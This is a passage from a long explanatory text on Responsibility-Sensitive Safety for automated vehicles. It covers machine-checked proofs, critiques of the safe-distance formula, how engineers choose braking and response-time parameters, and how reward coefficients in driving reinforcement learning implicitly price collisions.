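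The proof above also covers only two cars in one lane, and other encounters need their own conditions and responses. Hasuo accepts that a complete set of rules would take an enormous effort, but he thinks the work is worthwhile because each rule has to be proved only once.

### Checking the proof by machine

Long proofs with many cases are prone to mistakes, so some researchers have used computers to check them. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) modelled RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their model car may use any acceleration within its limits while the gap is safe and must brake at b_min or harder once it is not, so the proof has to cover every acceleration these rules allow.

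It turns on a condition that stays true however often the car makes a new decision:

x_r + v_r² / (2 b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f² / (2 b_max),

where x_r and x_f are the positions of the rear and front cars. In words, the point where the rear car would stop is never beyond the point where the front car would. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the formula gives the shortest distance that works. Reduce it by any amount, however small, and there is a sequence of permitted actions that ends in a crash. A company that wants shorter gaps therefore has to change its assumptions, since the formula has no slack to remove.

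Strauss and Mitsch then narrowed the model to a controller that makes one definite choice at each step, and proved that the model allows everything the controller does. Another proof covers the translation into Python, assuming that the computer's rounded numbers behave like exact ones. Monitors derived from the model compare the simulated car's behaviour with the behaviour the proof covers. In one test, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

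A formula can also easily change on its way to a reader. The paper prints the second term as ½ a instead of ½ a ρ². This makes no difference when ρ = 1 second, but with ρ = 2 seconds and a = 2 m/s² the printed formula leaves the gap 3 metres short. KeYmaera X could not have accepted the printed version, because it allows crashes, so an engineer who copied it from the page would be using an unverified formula.

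Strauss and Mitsch also simplified how RSS divides responsibility when two cars meet head-on in one lane. The original RSS expects the car in the wrong lane to brake harder than the one in its own lane. The version they verified uses the same braking value for both, which still prevents the collision but no longer places more responsibility on the driver in the wrong lane. They leave sideways movement to future work, and their model also omits tyre friction.

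Later projects have extended this kind of proof towards real controllers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves the absence of collisions for a car in a single lane, excluding starting positions from which no controller could avoid a crash. *ScenicProver* (2025) also covers the sensors. It uses Lean 4, a proof assistant, to prove that a filter on the car's commands keeps the car at a safe distance when the measurements are accurate. That accuracy rests partly on guarantees from the makers of the radar and laser sensors. For conditions outside those guarantees, the method runs simulations with a target confidence of 99.9 per cent, so the assurance for the whole car combines a proof with a statistical estimate.

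### Hills, bends and a missing case

Koopman and two colleagues tested the formula against ordinary physics. Intel paid for the research and employed one of them, Jack Weast, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to work.

Their main complaint is that the formula treats b_min as a fixed number. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, and gravity and steering both use up some of that grip. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can push against the road with a force of up to half the car's weight. The car can then brake at 4.9 m/s² on a level, straight stretch, which is more than the 4 m/s² in the cautious setting. With the same friction, it can brake at only 3.9 m/s² on a one-in-ten descent. On a level bend with a radius of 120 metres, taken at 20 m/s, turning uses enough of the grip to leave about 3.6 m/s² for braking. In both places the assumption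 that the car can brake at 4 m/s² is false, so the proof no longer applies.

Vehicles also differ in how hard they can brake. The one in front may have better tyres than its maker fitted, and the one behind may have worn or overheated brakes. Grip can differ even on the same stretch of snowy road, if the first car brakes on a cleared track and the second brakes on ice slightly to one side of it.

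Koopman and colleagues also found a collision that the formula misses. Suppose a loaded lorry can brake at only 4 m/s², and the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of half a second. Both are travelling at 20 m/s. Because the car would stop in a much shorter distance than the lorry, the formula produces a negative number, then takes the maximum of that number and zero, giving a safe distance of zero. But during the response time the car speeds up to 21 m/s while the lorry slows to 18 m/s, which closes the gap by 0.75 metres. The gap closes by another 1.1 metres before their speeds match. The car therefore needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. With a smaller gap, it hits the lorry while both are braking.

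The original proof excludes this case by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max, but the assumption appears in the middle of the proof rather than in the statement of the result, where an engineer would look for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a larger b_min for automated cars, arguing that they can brake more effectively than people. Raising b_min brings it closer to b_max, where the proof stops applying. Koopman and colleagues repaired the formula by also computing the smallest gap during braking and taking the larger of the two distances.

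Varying road conditions are harder to deal with. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the calculated safe distance depends on how well each can brake. It is 40.5 metres with good brakes on a good surface, but 695 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. Neither distance can be used in all conditions, since no one would accept a gap of 695 metres on a warm summer day or could defend one of 40.5 metres on ice.

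Koopman and colleagues respond by dividing the conditions a vehicle may meet into many small domains, such as a flat dry motorway at around 55 miles per hour, and proving safety separately within each. The vehicle estimates which domain it is in and uses that domain's distance. They admit that this may seem to just move the uncertainty elsewhere, and to some extent it does. But each proof holds exactly within its domain's limits, so the remaining doubt is whether the vehicle has picked the right domain. If it mistakes ice for wet tarmac, for example, it will use a following distance that was proved safe for wet tarmac, not for ice.

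The response time can vary too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers cars that send some of their planning to a remote computer, which saves energy but adds network delay. It introduces a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous. Suppose remote planning raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds and switching back to the car's own computer takes 0.05 seconds. With the other brisk values, the car needs 27.7 metres while it plans remotely and 23.4 metres if it switches back first. Between those distances the car is in the guarded state and prepares to switch. Below 23.4 metres it switches and brakes.

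A proper response that begins with a sudden hard stop is uncomfortable and can cause a crash behind. Another extension, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' *Vision Zero*, generalises the safe distance to any pattern of braking, including one that starts gently and builds up. The proof still holds, but the gap must be longer because the car has to start braking earlier.

All these versions set the distance for an unlikely combination of events. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult situations for testing driving software, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It replaces them with a variant based on physical limits, because a car can still be able to avoid a crash in a situation that is unsafe by RSS standards. In the drone recordings of motorway cut-ins, the conservative distances prevented every crash but caused some needless braking.

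### Not causing a crash and avoiding one

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have liked to guarantee zero accidents, but a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. It can rule out that risk only by staying parked. They therefore promise only that the car will never be part of the cause of an accident. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions, a result they call "utopia", but on real roads the promise covers only the car's own conduct.

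This is a choice between values. Critics soon objected that RSS was a way for manufacturers to escape liability. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied that human judgement "includes avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". The fifth rule supports his reply, because it requires an RSS car to evade a misbehaving driver if it can do so without endangering anyone else. Shashua says the car may break traffic law to do this, for example by crossing a solid line.

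However, the rule does not allow an RSS car to avoid one crash by causing a milder one. Shashua argues that judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something, such as a baby in the back seat of the car that seemed better to hit. He says that society could allow such trades by making whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it, but that Mobileye chose to leave this out. Read literally, the limit forbids a car to scrape an empty parked car to spare a pedestrian, as the equally weighted planner did in the example based on Gerdes and Thornton.

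The difference between not causing a crash and avoiding one matters most when the car has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. Suppose the car is doing 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. With a one-second response and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 26 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. At 8 m/s it would have needed 12 metres. A driver who saw a restless child at the kerb might well have slowed down, but RSS does not require it. Adopting RSS alone therefore does not faithfully implement a company's commitment to "protect pedestrians first".

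Where the pedestrian has priority, fault depends on the calculated distance. In another of the paper's examples, a person is running along a residential street at 10 km/h, and a car may cross their path only if it is far enough ahead. The paper gives this distance as roughly 15 metres, using the same half-second response and 2 m/s² of acceleration and braking as an earlier example, but those values give about 5 metres. If a car crosses 10 metres ahead and the two collide, the car is responsible under the published figure and the runner under the recalculated one.

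Blame can also fall on the driver behind. Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² because its sensors have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. A person following 25 metres behind at the same speed takes a second to react, brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the car. Avoiding the crash would have required a gap of 28 metres, so RSS holds the person responsible for following too closely. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman similarly imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that it crashes twice as often as human drivers but is never at fault, which makes its passengers no safer. The gentler braking in *Vision Zero* would prevent some of these crashes, but it is an engineering option, not a duty to the driver behind.

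RSS does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, partly because such a duty would complicate the safety proof. Under RSS, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if the front car also had a duty to speed up. It might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead. Resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof.

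Under RSS, some crashes have no responsible party. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the lead car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, leaving the following car no room to stop or swerve. The following car is not to blame, because it was entitled to assume that the lead car was responding properly to whatever lay ahead, and the lead car was not in the collision. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) raises the related difficulty that, because of delays, two cars may place the start of the danger at different times, and that it is not obvious that every accident has such a moment.

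Shashua challenged critics to find an accident for which RSS would assign blame differently from common sense. He reported finding none among 37 types of crash, defined by the US road safety agency, that represent about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. However, Mobileye acknowledges one exception in its published analysis. If a car pulls out across a route that has priority, and a car on that route could have stopped but did not, RSS may assign blame only to the second car, while most people would also blame the first. Mobileye answers that the model errs towards blaming its own vehicle and will never clear it where human judgement would find it at fault. This is reassuring about the vehicle's conduct when it has priority, but less helpful to a regulator who wants to use the same rules to apportion blame between two parties.

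The safety claims use the same wording. Mobileye expects its vehicles to be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human drivers, and Shashua's similar figure counts collisions that the car causes. Neither figure measures how often the cars will be in a crash. Koopman would report both total harm per mile and at-fault crashes, because comparing them could show whether a fleet has made the roads safer or has shifted the blame to other drivers.

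## Choosing the numbers in a safety margin

The RSS proof holds whether a car drives cautiously or briskly, so an engineer who adopts the formula still has to choose a response time, an acceleration and two braking rates. Engineers have taken these values from the physical limits of cars, the rules taught in driving schools and recordings of how people drive. Some have looked for values that also keep traffic moving. Depending on the values chosen, the required distance between two cars at the same speed varies by a factor of more than ten.

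### Engineering limits and a standard

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a documentation page for the company's RSS software library, explains how its developers chose their starting values. They assume a response time of 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for everyone else. Acceleration is at most 3.5 m/s², and braking is at least 4 and at most 8 m/s². The page describes these values as suggestions, "open for discussion".

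Intel settled on 4 m/s² for the least braking and 8 m/s² for the hardest, a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so the car ahead could stop harder than this assumes. Allowing for 12 would add 16 metres to the gap at 100 km/h. But Intel points out that a wide spread between the least and the hardest braking makes a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic.

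Intel chose its values for sideways movement to fit the width of the lane. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. Cars can swerve hard enough to cross that in well under a second, but a formula that allowed for this would treat every neighbouring car as a danger. Intel therefore looked for values that keep a drifting car within the half metre. With a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², the car drifts 0.4 metres during a 2-second response. Braking at 0.8 m/s² then stops the drift in another 0.1 metres. Because the assumption about what a neighbouring car might do comes from the lane width, it is little guide to how neighbouring cars actually move.

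The engineering association IEEE published a standard in 2022, IEEE 2846, that names the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers can follow it and still assume different braking for the same lorry. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) lists IEEE 2846 among the efforts to standardise RSS, but the standard does not require RSS.

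### Fitting the formula to a rule or to recordings

German driving schools teach that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses this rule to set the RSS distance with which it identifies dangerous moments in drone recordings of German motorways. It takes a response time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s², then sets minimum braking at 6 m/s² so that the distance roughly matches the rule. At 100 km/h, the RSS formula gives 48 metres and the rule gives 50. At 50 km/h, they give 21 and 25 metres.

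This target is a norm, which is an advantage if the commitment is to drive as one should. But the braking figure of 6 m/s² was chosen to make the total match the target, and the proof still holds only if the car brakes at least that hard. On the wet road in the earlier example, the tyres allow only 4.9 m/s². A response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and minimum braking of 6.4 m/s² also give 50 metres at 100 km/h, so the engineer cannot use a rule about gaps to determine which combination is true of the car.

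Most calibration studies start from recordings of people instead. In 2021, Naumann, Stiller and colleagues published a parameter analysis for car-following on German highways, using the same collection of drone recordings. Lin and colleagues describe the aim as parameter sets that allow thorough safety checks without impeding traffic. Königshof, Oboril and colleagues (2022) studied overtaking in *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways*.

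Two overlapping teams published calibrations in the journal *Transportation Research Part C* in 2021. Xu, Wang and colleagues used naturalistic driving data, from people's ordinary journeys, in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers* (2021). Liu, Wang and colleagues dealt with cut-ins in *Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance* (2021). In Los Angeles, Huang, Elli and colleagues turned calibration into an optimisation problem in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021). Collisions are too rare to fit to, so their method checks the parameters against both safe and safety-critical moments.

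Recordings of ordinary driving are a poor source for one parameter, the hardest braking that the car ahead might do, because they may contain no emergency stops. Suppose the hardest braking in a recording is 5 m/s² and the engineer uses that instead of 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the distance under the cautious setting from the previous section falls from 56.5 to 41.5 metres, although the cars ahead can still brake as hard as before.

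### How often drivers keep the distance

Many drivers keep less than the distance taught in German driving schools, where the half-speed rule amounts to a gap of 1.8 seconds. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), a study for German insurers, used drones to measure gaps between vehicles at accident black spots and comparison points. UDV counts any gap under 2 seconds as critical. On two-lane carriageways, more than 60 per cent of the gaps in the left-hand lane were under 2 seconds and 28 per cent were under 1 second. In the right-hand lane, 23 per cent were under 2 seconds. Short gaps between cars became more common as traffic increased, while lorry drivers changed their behaviour little.

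In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch found something similar in American recordings from 2005 of 2,442 vehicles on a boulevard and 6,101 on a highway. They assumed that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that a human driver takes 2 seconds to respond. They left out cars that were more than five times the safe distance behind the car ahead. Among the rest, the gap was too short 52 per cent of the time on the boulevard and 61 per cent on the highway. They repeated the calculation with a response time of 0.3 seconds, their estimate for an automated car.

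The table shows how much the verdict depends on the setting. The distances are for two cars at the same speed.

| Setting | Response time | Gap at 50 km/h | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| German half-speed rule | – | 25 m | 50 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 21 m | 48 m |
| Intel, starting values | 1 s | 41 m | 104 m |
| Althoff and Lösch, human driver | 2 s | 28 m | 56 m |
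| Althoff and Lösch, automated car | 0.3 s | 4 m | 8 m |

A driver who stays 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead at 100 km/h leaves a gap of 56 metres. That is enough for every row except Intel's, where the formula requires almost twice that distance. Under Intel's values, every gap that UDV calls critical would be too short, and so would many that UDV accepts.

A formula fitted to these drivers describes how people drive, but the commitment is about how they ought to drive. In the left-hand lane of a two-lane carriageway, the median gap is between 1 and 2 seconds, so a setting that matched the typical driver there would permit gaps that UDV calls critical. Insufficient distance also accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022, more than any other cause.

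The engineer could fit the numbers to careful drivers only, but would then have to decide how careful, and the recordings can't settle that. Crash locations can't settle it either. In the left-hand lane of three-lane carriageways, gaps under 2 seconds were less common at the black spots (43 per cent of all gaps) than at the comparison points (52 per cent). Huang and colleagues introduce a standard by separating safe moments from critical ones, but somebody has to decide which moments count as critical before the fitting starts.

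### Whether long gaps invite cut-ins

A practical argument for staying close to local habits is that if an automated car leaves 104 metres where others leave 50, another driver will move into the space. The car then has to brake to restore its distance, which opens a new space for the next driver and forces those behind to brake as well. A margin that looks safer in the formula could therefore produce more short gaps and more hard braking. Althoff and Lösch report that some people recommend deliberately keeping an unsafe distance for this reason.

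They tested the argument by treating each recorded car as if it were automated. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, the gaps that drivers already keep would be too short only 3 per cent of the time on the boulevard and 1 per cent on the highway. Just after another car had merged in front, the gaps would be too short 11 per cent of the time on the boulevard and 14 per cent on the highway, compared with 48 and 79 per cent for a human response time. Automated cars could therefore keep ordinary gaps safely. Short gaps also do not stop other drivers from merging, since in about a quarter of the merges the gap was already too short for a human follower before the other car moved into it.

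The result depends heavily on the assumption that both cars brake equally hard. Under that assumption, the automated car needs a gap of only 8 metres at 100 km/h. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car can count on only 6, it needs 24 metres, and if it can count on only 4, it needs 57. The test shows that a fast-reacting car with good brakes has little need of long gaps. But Althoff and Lösch replayed the recorded drivers' movements, so those drivers could not react to a longer gap, and the test does not measure how many would move into one.

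Waymo accepted the risk of leaving more room. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, found that its automated cars kept significantly larger headways than human drivers, although the company has since changed its cars' driving style.

### Safety and traffic flow

Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 m/s, about 1,170 cars an hour pass a given point with the cautious setting's 56.5-metre gap, and about 2,670 with the brisk setting's 22-metre gap. To carry the same number of cars at that speed, a city would need more than twice as many lanes if all traffic used the cautious setting instead of the brisk one.

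In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that improving safety need not slow drivers this much. Lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens every journey by two-thirds, even for careful drivers. They propose a system for ordinary cars that leaves careful drivers alone and brakes gently when a driver gets too close to the car in front.

For this they use the generalised safe distance, which allows any pattern of braking, or braking profile. They recommend a profile in which braking increases at a constant rate, the jerk limit, until it reaches b_min and then stays there.

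At 20 m/s, with b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8, a car that could brake at the full 4 m/s² immediately would need a gap of 25 metres. The gap grows to 35 metres if braking builds up by 4 m/s² each second, and to 44 metres if it builds up by 2 m/s² each second. By the same calculation as before, increasing the gap from 25 to 44 metres cuts lane capacity from 2,400 cars an hour to about 1,460. Building up braking more gently therefore requires more road space, so the case for throughput has to rest on something else.

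Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case for gentle braking on false alarms. Existing emergency systems brake so violently that a mistaken stop is itself dangerous, so manufacturers set the threshold for braking very high and the systems miss some real dangers. A mistaken gentle stop does less harm, so a gentler system can have a lower threshold and can also work at motorway speeds. The researchers cite a 64 per cent reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes for cars with existing warning and braking systems, and estimate that their own would eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. The 99 per cent figure comes from assuming that the system fails in fewer than one dangerous situation in a hundred, not from road data.

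Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tried to make RSS less cautious and measured the effect. They replaced the formula's maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, if it was positive, and added a standstill gap. With Intel's starting values at 50 km/h, a car holding its speed would then need 26 metres plus the standstill gap, instead of 41 metres. The assumed maximum acceleration accounts for nearly all the difference between Intel's distance and the German rule's at that speed.

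They ran both versions on 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai, of which 223 were near-crashes. With the modified version, the car drove faster, followed more closely and accelerated more comfortably. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes. In most of them, the modified version raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with another.

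Some of the original caution therefore seems to have added little safety in these episodes. Intel had considered a similar change and rejected it. Its developers objected that the software would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as rolling downhill, and that a legal minimum distance would apply regardless of the car's planned motion. Both objections still apply. The guarantee now holds only if the car does not accelerate harder than it did a moment earlier.

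*Optimization of Adaptive Cruise Control Strategies Based on the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model* (2025) takes its parameters from a car-following model fitted to Shanghai drivers. It uses the RSS distance as a target instead of a constraint, because the distance is awkward to use as a constraint in the planner. The planner minimises the squared difference between the predicted and target gaps, plus penalties for strong or changing acceleration.

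Because the planner squares the difference between the actual distance and the safe distance, it penalizes being 5 metres too close as much as being 5 metres too far away. The proof treats the safe distance as a minimum, but the planner treats it as a target that it can miss in either direction, and the penalty weights determine how much of that distance it gives up for comfort. The design improved both safety and comfort in simulated emergency stops. But someone who reads that the car uses RSS could wrongly conclude that it never gets closer than the safe distance.

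### Estimating by scene and sweeping a range

Limits on acceleration and braking vary with the weather, the road surface, the vehicle and the driver, so a single setting cannot suit every road. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how nearby road users will move over the next few seconds, using RSS distances as one of its inputs. To calculate those distances, it fixes the response time at 0.8 seconds on highways but infers the acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of traffic in each scene. The aim is to make the distances more realistic and less conservative.

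SafeCast's average error on American recordings was 1.54 metres, against 1.74 for the best earlier system in the comparison. Fitting to behaviour is the right method for a forecast, which should describe what people will do. In a controller, the same estimate would determine how much room the car leaves. On a dry afternoon when nobody has braked hard, it would underestimate how hard the car ahead can brake, and the gap would be too short the first time that car braked in an emergency.

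Another approach is to vary the assumptions and see which conclusions still hold. Laughter's *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) examined 745,540 moments of car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. The study uses its own risk measure, which projects what would happen if the car in front braked now. The projection depends on assumptions about how hard the front car brakes, how quickly the driver behind reacts and how hard that driver brakes. Laughter tried three values of each, for 27 combinations.

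Among the moments that count as safe by time to collision, the share in which the projection ended in a crash ranged from 0.3 to 66.4 per cent, with a median near 15. The average share rose from 6.1 to 38.7 per cent when the reaction time increased from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and from 10.3 to 30.3 per cent when the front car's braking went from gentlest to hardest. It fell from 34.5 to 10.9 per cent when the rear car braked harder.

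The ranking of the lanes by risk also changed. Its median correlation with the ranking under the central setting was only 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order. Laughter treats only findings that hold across the settings as reliable, and says that any single risk value "must travel with its assumptions".

A sweep shows how much the results depend on an assumption, but not which value is right. In a separate simulation, the central setting predicted contact in 16.5 per cent of the tests, but 30.2 per cent ended in contact. The simulated drivers braked more gently than the 6 m/s² that the setting assumed, which only a comparison with their behaviour could reveal. A car also has to act on one value at a time, so its manufacturer still has to choose one, though a sweep can inform that choice.

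### Who should choose

The people who developed RSS expected others to help choose the parameters. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents RSS as a way to start a discussion among manufacturers, regulators and the public. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", and engineers can tune them to what society expects in each place. But German drivers learn to leave a gap of 1.8 seconds, and in the left-hand lane of a two-lane carriageway most leave barely that or less. A company that wants to respect the local culture has to decide whether to use the gap drivers are taught or the gap they usually leave.

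The response time and the minimum braking rate are facts about the company's own car, which the company can measure and ought to demonstrate. The maximum braking to assume for the car ahead is a decision about which emergencies the following car must be ready for. Testing the company's car can't settle that decision, and people in both cars bear the consequences, so the case for having a public authority set the number is strongest here. The authority would probably need to set several values, for the different road conditions that Koopman and colleagues describe.

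If companies published their values, outsiders could check the cars against them. Suppose a company announces that its cars use Intel's starting values, and someone films one of them following another car at a steady 100 km/h with a gap of 60 metres. The formula requires 104 metres, so the car has either breached its own limit or is using different values. Without the announcement, the film would show little, because 60 metres is more than enough under the motorway setting, which requires 48. Testers could measure the response time and braking rate on a track. Safety researchers could also debate openly whether to assume that the car ahead brakes at 8 or 12 m/s², a choice that changes the required gap by 16 metres.

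If the software estimates its parameters from each scene, the company has no single value to announce. It would have to disclose how the software makes the estimates and log the values used at each moment. Otherwise the company could explain almost any gap after the event by citing the software's estimates at the time.

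## Reward coefficients and the price they put on a crash

A safety margin governs one thing at a time, such as the gap to the car ahead. A vehicle also has to balance that gap against arriving on time, staying in lane and giving its passengers a smooth ride. Most planners and learning systems do this by adding the aims into one score, in which the ratio between two reward coefficients sets how much of one aim the vehicle gives up for a given amount of the other. An engineer who sets the coefficients therefore decides how many minutes of delay a collision is worth, even if nobody has stated that trade-off explicitly.

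### One score for every aim

A planner calculates the score of each path it is considering and takes the best one. In reinforcement learning, the software drives a very large number of trips, usually in a simulator, and gradually adjusts its policy to raise the total reward per trip. That total is called the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r_t is the reward at time step t, often a tenth of a second long. In most designs, each r_t is itself a sum of aims multiplied by their coefficients.

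*CRAFT* (2026), a method for refining driving policies, deducts 5 points for a collision (before an adjustment for speed) and 2 points for running a red light. A vehicle would therefore score higher by running two red lights to avoid an otherwise certain collision, but not by running three. It would also score higher by running one red light if that lowered the chance of a collision by more than 40 percentage points.

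The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving. It deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so the extra 5 points represent the commitment to protect vulnerable people. But it also deducts 15 for leaving the road. If a car must either run onto an empty verge or hit a pedestrian, these end-of-trip scores give it no reason to choose the verge.

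### Crashing halfway or staying parked

In the best-documented study of reward coefficients, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 had fully described its reward, its time steps and the conditions that end a trip, so the team wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

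"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty: it mixes in hints about how to drive, ranks trips in an order people would reject, tolerates too much risk, or contains a loophole that a learning system can exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing aims, aims counted twice, coefficients tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

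The simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could calculate scores for both cars under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crashed car the higher score. One of the seven was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards.

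One of the other six reward functions was for driving through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earns up to 5 points, depending on its speed, and loses 0.1 points as a time penalty. A collision deducts 10 points. Driving half of a 125-metre route and then crashing scores about 600, while standing still until the 50-second time limit scores −50.

The time penalty causes a further problem. It is 1 point per second, so waiting ten seconds behind an obstacle is penalized as much as hitting it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that a human driver would wait, but the learning system may drive into the obstacle because a long enough wait is penalized more than the crash.

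The size of the collision penalty alone can also be a misleading guide to how strongly a reward discourages crashes. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. Wrecking the car therefore deducts only as much as the car earns by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The main deterrent was that a crash ended the trip, so the car lost the points for the remaining distance. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports safe policies even with the crash penalty set to zero, provided that the car earned nothing after a collision.

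### The indifference point

Two of the nine reward functions did rank the crash below the parked car. To test these, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash would make driving and parking equally good. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash:

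p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(parked)).

The top of the fraction is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the bottom is what it gains by arriving. The trip that ends in a crash adds half a trip of driving, so the distance per crash is

(p / (1 − p) + ½) × trip length.

If a trip is 10 km and the car scores 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash, driving and staying parked score equally on average when there is one successful trip per crash (100/100). Counting the crashed trip as half a trip, this indifference point is one crash every 1.5 × 10 = 15 km. A car that crashes once every 16 km therefore scores better on average by driving than by staying parked. Moving the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, which corresponds to 99,999.5 successful trips per crash, requires a penalty of about 10 million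 points.

LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has the stricter of the two reward functions that passed the first check. Its crash penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, or about 2,330 points at the system's average speed of 1.35 m/s. LeTS-Drive also deducts points for time, so a successful trip of 40 metres scores −31 and two minutes at a standstill score −120. With this 89-point advantage, driving scores the same as waiting if there is one crash for every 25 successful trips, or one per 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a crash score that omits the speed term, but their final figure includes it.) For the other reward, which is for crossing intersections, the indifference point is one crash per 110 metres, or about every five or six crossings.

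The simulator's time limit also affects how strict the reward is, though few people would list it among the safety parameters. If the LeTS-Drive calculation allowed one minute at a standstill instead of two, the car would lose 60 points by waiting and the indifference point would move to one crash per 3.2 km, making the reward three times as strict.

Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied them by 37 to allow for drunkenness. This implies roughly one crash every 2,000 km for a drunk teenager and every 75,000 km for a sober one. Even the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving by a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, and none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. The table shows the penalties that would put the indifference point at the drunk and sober crash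 rates in the example with 10 km trips.

| Indifference point | Crash penalty, if arriving earns 100 |
|---|---|
| One crash per 15 km | 100 |
| One per 2,000 km (drunk teenager) | about 20,000 |
| One per 75,000 km (sober teenager) | about 750,000 |
| One per million km | about 10 million |

An indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. Even with a penalty of 100, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred scores 98 on average and one that crashes on one trip in ten scores 80, so training still favors the safer policy. The low penalty matters when less safe driving earns points in other ways. Crashing instead of arriving loses 200 points, so a faster driving style that gains 1 point per trip raises the average score unless it adds more than one crash per 200 trips, or 2,000 km. With a penalty of 10 million, the limit is about one added crash per 100 million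 km.

### Why designers keep the penalty low

Raising the crash penalty can stop a system from learning to drive, because it has to crash before it can learn. Suppose a beginner crashes on one trip in ten. With a penalty of 10 million, its average score is about −1 million per trip, while staying parked scores 0. The system learns to stay parked, which is the best choice at its current skill. It then gains no more driving experience, so it never becomes good enough for driving to score higher than staying parked.

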